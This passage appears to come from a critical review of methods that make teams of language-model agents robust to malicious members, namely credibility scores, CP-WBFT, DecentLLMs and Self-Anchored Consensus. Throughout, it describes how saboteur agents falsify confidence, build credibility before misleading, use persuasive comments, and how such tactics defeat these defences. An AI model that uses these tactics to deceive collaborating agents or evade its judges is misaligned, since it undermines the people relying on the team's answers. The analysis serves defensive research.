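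Under the published rule, a wrong answer lowers the score of everyone who contributed to it, but the paper's examples follow a slightly different rule. After one wrong answer, an agent with a contribution of 0.15 rose from 0.4593 to 0.4617, and one with 0.25 fell from 0.4711 to 0.4688. Agents with 0.20 hardly changed. These figures fit η = 0.1 if the contribution counts only as far as it differs from the average of five agents, 0.2:

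```
new score = old score × (1 + 0.1 × (c − 0.2) × r)
```

In the examples, an agent's score changes by at most about 2% per question. Suppose that three saboteurs each lose 2% per question and two honest agents each gain 2%. The honest pair wins a weighted vote once each honest agent's score is more than 1.5 times a saboteur's, which takes 11 questions. A saboteur could also do good work at first to build credibility and use it later. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries more sophisticated than theirs might escape detection.

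The main tests used teams of five small models, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. A coordinator model, which the method assumes is trustworthy, wrote the final answer using the members' outputs and scores. On three sets of questions with definite answers, the scores raised accuracy by 5.5 to 25.5 points compared with the same coordinator without them. On open research questions, where a judge model also graded the results, the change ranged from −7 to +51 points.

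On school mathematics, however, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores, even though three of the five members were adversaries. This is possible only if the adversaries often gave the right answer, and the researchers found that some switched to it during the discussion. The method's success against an adversarial majority may therefore not extend to adversaries that stick to their wrong answers.

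The method also depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B, the accuracy of the best mathematics team fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for five agents. GPT-4o mini often approved wrong programs, even though it had a reference solution and the test functions. A single agent solved 32% of 50 programming problems before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%. Running the tests would have given the scores a much sounder basis than a model's opinion of the code. The researchers concede that a judge strong enough to rate the members might do better by doing the task itself.

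### Confidence weights in CP-WBFT

CP-WBFT, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, needs no record of past work. The name stands for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerant" consensus, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence value between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
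3. The answer with the highest average confidence becomes the result. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

Suppose four agents answer that the shop delivers an order of exactly 50 euros free of charge, each with a confidence of 0.9. A fifth answers that the shop charges 5 euros, with a confidence of 1.0. The fifth agent's answer wins because its average confidence is higher. Adding up the confidences instead would give 3.6 against 1.0, but in a complete network it would be too late to do so, because the other four would already have adopted the fifth agent's answer in the second step.

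Zheng and colleagues obtain the confidence values either by asking the agent for a number or by training a small classifier, called a hidden-level probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. In separate tests on mathematics and safety questions, the best probes for the two Llama models were correct 84% to 95% of the time. A probe's output is harder to fake than a self-report, but developers can use a probe only if they have access to the model's activations.

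### The claim about six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT remains reliable when six of seven agents are malicious. The agents they call malicious were weaker models, with GPT-3.5 used when the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 used when it was Llama 3.1. All the agents had the same instructions to answer the question helpfully, and the self-report prompt included an instruction to "honestly assess" their confidence. No agent was told to mislead the team or falsify its confidence, and the probe did not use what the agents said about it.

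For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model usually answered correctly and the weaker one often got wrong. Even so, with self-reported confidence and a complete network, 70% of the first answers in mathematics were right. If the honest agent was always right, the six supposedly malicious agents would have been right 65% of the time.

Self-reported confidence worked much worse on safety questions, which test whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the complete network, the team's result was right on only three of the ten questions. In a star network with a weak model at the hub, the agents' average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 4.3%.

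The strongest results come from the hidden-level probe. The first answers were right 14.3% of the time, or one in seven, which fits a strong agent that was always right and six weak ones that were always wrong. The team's result was then right on all ten questions in every network. The share of agents that ended up with the right answer seems to depend only on how many neighbours the strong agent had:

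| Network | Agents right at the end | As a fraction | Neighbours that copied the strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 7/7 | 6 |
| Star, strong agent at the hub | 100% | 7/7 | 6 |
| Tree, random or layered | 57.1% | 4/7 | 3 |
| Chain | 42.9% | 3/7 | 2 |
| Star, weak agent at the hub | 28.6% | 2/7 | 1 |

The probe therefore identified the better of two models on questions chosen because the models differed. This could help a developer who runs all the agents and does not know which one to trust on a given question. It is not evidence that the probe would work against six agents that cooperate to deceive the seventh.

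These experiments do not refute the one-third limit that Lamport and colleagues proved for unsigned messages. That limit covers the worst that faulty members might do, so refuting it would take a procedure that also withstands faulty agents that all claim a confidence of 1.0, or that send different answers to different colleagues. The limit also concerns agreement, whereas the experiments measured whether answers were right.

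Zheng and colleagues' comparison with "traditional" agents has a similar problem. They conclude that language-model agents are more reliable, since traditional teams fail with more than two or three malicious members. But they supplied the traditional agents' answers directly and made the malicious ones always wrong, so a team with two malicious agents out of seven started with an accuracy of exactly 5/7. The six malicious language models, by contrast, were often right.

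### Leaderless scoring in DecentLLMs

In some systems, one agent, the leader, proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A malicious leader can waste a round, and the others may approve a mediocre proposal only because it is better than their own. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, which has no leader. Worker agents answer the question separately, and a second group, the evaluators, scores every answer.

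Each evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores through a protocol that prevents any evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients. They then combine the scores for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

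For a single number, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If five evaluators score an answer 80, 84, 85, 90 and 0, the average is 67.8 but the median is 84, so one hostile evaluator has little effect on the median. The method assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, that the honest evaluators can recognise a good answer, and that messages arrive within a fixed time limit.

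DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 64 for leader-based voting with a two-thirds majority and 50 with a simple majority. Jo and Park only simulated the leader-based methods, by taking the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes. With nine workers, that is the fourth-ranked answer under a two-thirds majority and the fifth under a simple majority. The comparison shows that the evaluators' first choice was right more often than their fourth or fifth, but a real leader might have proposed a better answer.

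The evaluators were also much stronger than the workers. They included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while the workers were open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. As with credibility scores, there is no comparison with an evaluator answering the questions itself, which is the obvious baseline.

In one detailed example, the winning answer was correct and scored 88.2, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0. The Byzantine worker's answer scored 28.5. Byzantine workers in these tests inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which evaluators can notice more easily than a plausible mistake.

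Jo and Park then gradually added Byzantine evaluators to the eight honest ones in this example. The added evaluators gave the Byzantine worker full marks and everyone else zero. The method still chose a right answer with six of them, but with seven it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. Even with seven, an ordinary median of the total scores would have ranked the two best honest answers first, with 66 points each to the Byzantine worker's 39.

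The clearest advantage of having no leader is speed in the worst case. DecentLLMs reached a decision in about 221 seconds no matter how many agents were Byzantine. In Jo and Park's simulations, leader-based systems took longer with each additional malicious leader.

### One round of Self-Anchored Consensus

In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent rates the answers it receives. Lee and colleagues designed it for teams without a trusted coordinator or panel. An agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round, it does the following:

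1. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores them with its own model, which has instructions to solve the problem independently first.
2. It picks out the neighbours whose answers score lower than its own.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring of these, up to a fixed number F.
4. It rewrites its answer with the remaining answers and their scores in view. It may also keep its old answer.

Suppose that seven agents in a complete network must calculate the delivery charge for an order of exactly 50 euros. The right answer is 0 euros, and F is 3. Agents 1 to 4 are reliable, agents 5 and 6 are weak, and agent 7 is an adversary that claims to be completely certain. This is what happens at agent 1:

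| Agent | Answer | Agent 1's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (itself) | 0 euros | 0.80 | own answer |
| 2 | 0 euros | 0.90 | kept |
| 3 | 0 euros | 0.85 | kept |
| 4 | 0 euros | 0.75 | kept |
| 5 | 5 euros | 0.40 | discarded |
| 6 | 5 euros | 0.30 | discarded |
| 7 | 5 euros | 0.20 | discarded |

Agents 4 to 7 all score below 0.80, but agent 1 may discard only three of their answers, so it keeps agent 4's. Agent 7's claim of certainty has no effect because agent 1 never uses it. The other six agents follow the same steps with their own scores, which may be quite different.

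An adversary can still influence its score through the content of its message. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a reassuring comment beside a bug could persuade reviewers to approve the code. SAC's agents exchanged short answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which gave adversaries little opportunity for this kind of persuasion.

### F-local faults and robust networks

F also stands for the number of faults the team should tolerate. A set of Byzantine agents is F-local if every agent outside the set has at most F neighbours in it. The total number of Byzantine agents can be much larger than F. For example, if agents 1, 4 and 7 in a ring of nine are Byzantine, the set is 1-local because each of the other six agents has only one Byzantine neighbour.

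Discarding messages can split a team into groups that no longer influence each other. Suppose agents 1 and 2 in a ring of nine hold one answer and agents 4 and 5 hold another. Each has one neighbour inside its pair and one outside. If each agent discards one message, it may discard the one from outside its pair, and the two pairs can then keep their different answers indefinitely.

A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside that group. The ring is only 1-robust, because in two separate pairs of adjacent agents, each agent has only one neighbour outside its own pair. A complete network of seven agents is 4-robust, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, so each of them has at least four neighbours outside the group.

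SAC requires an (F + 1)-robust network, which means that in at least one of any two separate groups, some agent has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group. Even if that agent discards F of their messages, it still receives one. With seven agents and F = 3, the network must be 4-robust, the maximum for a team of that size. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) presents a design, called a MERG, that reaches this maximum with as few links as possible. A seven-agent MERG has 18 links, compared with 21 in a complete network, so a team of seven using SAC to tolerate three faults can leave out at most three links.

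The idea comes from teams that must agree on a number, such as sensors or robots. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied how such teams can reach agreement when each member knows only its own neighbours. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a related rule in which each member ignores the F largest and F smallest values around it and averages the rest. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) explains that, in a suitable network, the reliable members converge on a value within the range of their starting values. Averaging suits temperatures better than delivery charges, since agents that start with 0 and 5 euros might settle on 2.50 euros, which would be wrong under any reading of the shop's rule.

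The number-averaging rule needs a denser network than SAC does. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that a (2F+1)-robust network is sufficient for agreement and that some 2F-robust networks fail. An agent needs at least 2F + 1 outside neighbours to be sure of hearing from a reliable one, because F of them may be Byzantine and the filter may discard another F. A network must be at least (F+1)-robust, but that does not guarantee agreement.

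In SAC's (F+1)-robust network, the one message that gets through may come from a Byzantine agent. This condition does not ensure that the reliable agents stay connected to each other after filtering, although Lee and colleagues conclude that they do. In a complete network of seven with three Byzantine agents, a reliable agent has three reliable neighbours and three Byzantine ones. If it gives the reliable neighbours the three lowest scores, all below its own, it discards their messages and keeps only those from Byzantine agents. SAC therefore depends on the quality of its scores as well as on the shape of the network. Meeting the stricter 2F + 1 condition with F = 3 would take at least 13 agents.

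### What the filter guarantees

Lee and colleagues also state that, in an (F+1)-robust network with F-local faults, no answer an agent keeps can score lower than the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. In their proof, they reason as if the filter always removed the F lowest scores, but SAC removes only neighbours that score below the agent itself.

Suppose agent 6, one of the weak agents, scores its own answer 0.20. It scores the four reliable agents' answers between 0.60 and 0.70, agent 5's answer 0.30 and the adversary's 0.25. None of these scores is below 0.20, so agent 6 discards nothing. This breaks the guarantee, because agent 6 keeps the adversary's answer at 0.25 although its lowest score for a reliable agent is 0.60.

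The guarantee does hold for a reliable agent, because its own answer is one of the reliable answers. But if that agent has little confidence in its correct answer and scores it 0.20, the guarantee ensures only that every answer the agent keeps scores at least 0.20. Always discarding the F lowest scores would give more protection in both cases, but it would also remove useful answers when fewer than F neighbours are faulty.

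Even when the guarantee holds, an agent can keep wrong answers, because the guarantee concerns only their scores. Suppose instead that agent 6 is sure that only orders above 50 euros qualify for free delivery. It gives "5 euros" a score of 0.90, whoever sends it, and "0 euros" a score of 0.30. It then discards three of the four right answers and keeps both of its neighbours' wrong ones. The guarantee still holds, since no answer it keeps scores below 0.30. Lee and colleagues name overconfident agents like this as a key weakness of SAC. The problem is likely to be worst when all the agents run on the same model, because they may then misjudge the same answers.

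### SAC and CP-WBFT against false confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in teams of four strong agents, two weak agents and one adversary. The adversary reported a confidence of 1.0 and sent a weak model's answer to a different question. The teams used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 for mathematics, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o for commonsense questions. In the complete network, the average accuracy of all seven agents changed as follows over six rounds:

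| Questions | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Commonsense (30 questions) | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |

These averages include the adversary, so they cannot exceed 85.7% if the adversary is always wrong. CP-WBFT's accuracy fell sharply on commonsense questions because each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour that claims to be more certain. One dishonest agent misled six honest ones on most questions, so the claim about six malicious agents does not hold for agents that falsify their confidence.

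The results are weaker evidence that SAC can withstand a capable adversary. Lee and colleagues tested only adversaries that gave answers to other questions, and an agent that solves the problem itself will usually notice such a mismatch. They did not test other kinds, such as an adversary that defends the most tempting wrong answer.

With 30 questions, a single answer is worth 3.3 points, and the result also depends on when the team stops. The strong agents' accuracy on the commonsense questions started at 83.3%, then was 66.7%, 80.0%, 73.3%, 76.7%, 70.0% and 83.3% over the six rounds. If the team had stopped after five rounds, SAC would have appeared to lower the strong agents' accuracy by 13 points.

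The same pattern appears on a larger test, RTE, in which agents judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the complete network, the strong agents were right 77% to 79% of the time after even-numbered rounds and 69% to 70% after odd-numbered ones. All the main results for SAC come from round six, an even-numbered round, so a developer would need to test several stopping points before relying on it.

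### Comparison with a single strong agent

An average over strong, weak and dishonest agents can stay level without making the team worth running. Lee and colleagues also report how often the strong agents were right before any communication, which shows what one of them would achieve alone. These are the percentages for SAC in complete networks:

| Questions | Strong model | Strong agent alone | Strong agents after SAC | Majority of honest agents after SAC |
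|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 78 | 78.0 |
| Commonsense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 83 | 82 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 | 72 | 74.6 |
| Five commonsense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53 | 56 | 56.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 | 67 | 76.7 |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 93 | 93.3 |

SAC improved on a lone Qwen3-4B agent on the larger tests, by 6.6 points on MATH-500 when the honest agents voted at the end. It did not improve on GPT-5 and made GPT-5.6 Sol worse. But in a smaller test with three adversaries and 30 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini agents improved from about 83% to 92%, judging by the averages. The same model lost 3 points on 100 problems, so the small samples may explain much of the difference.

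Any gain also has to justify the extra model calls. According to Lee and colleagues, a team of n agents needs n(1 + 2T) calls for T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer, then two in each round, one for scoring and one for rewriting. Seven agents running for six rounds therefore need 91 calls, compared with one for a single agent. This count assumes that an agent scores all its neighbours in one call, but the published scoring prompt handles only one answer. If agents made a separate call for each score, including their own, the total in a complete network would be 343.

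A developer who knows which agent is strong can use that agent alone. SAC makes more sense when nobody knows this. In the GPT-4o-mini mathematics team, a randomly chosen member was right only 53.7% of the time, while a vote of all seven after SAC was right 80% of the time. But a plain vote on the agents' first answers might have done just as well. If the four strong agents erred independently, at least three of them would be right on 83% of the problems, and three matching answers would usually win the vote because wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ.

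In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, all four strong agents answered every problem correctly before they communicated, so a majority vote of the seven agents' first answers would have scored 100% despite the three adversaries. After six rounds of SAC, a majority vote of their answers scored 93.3%.
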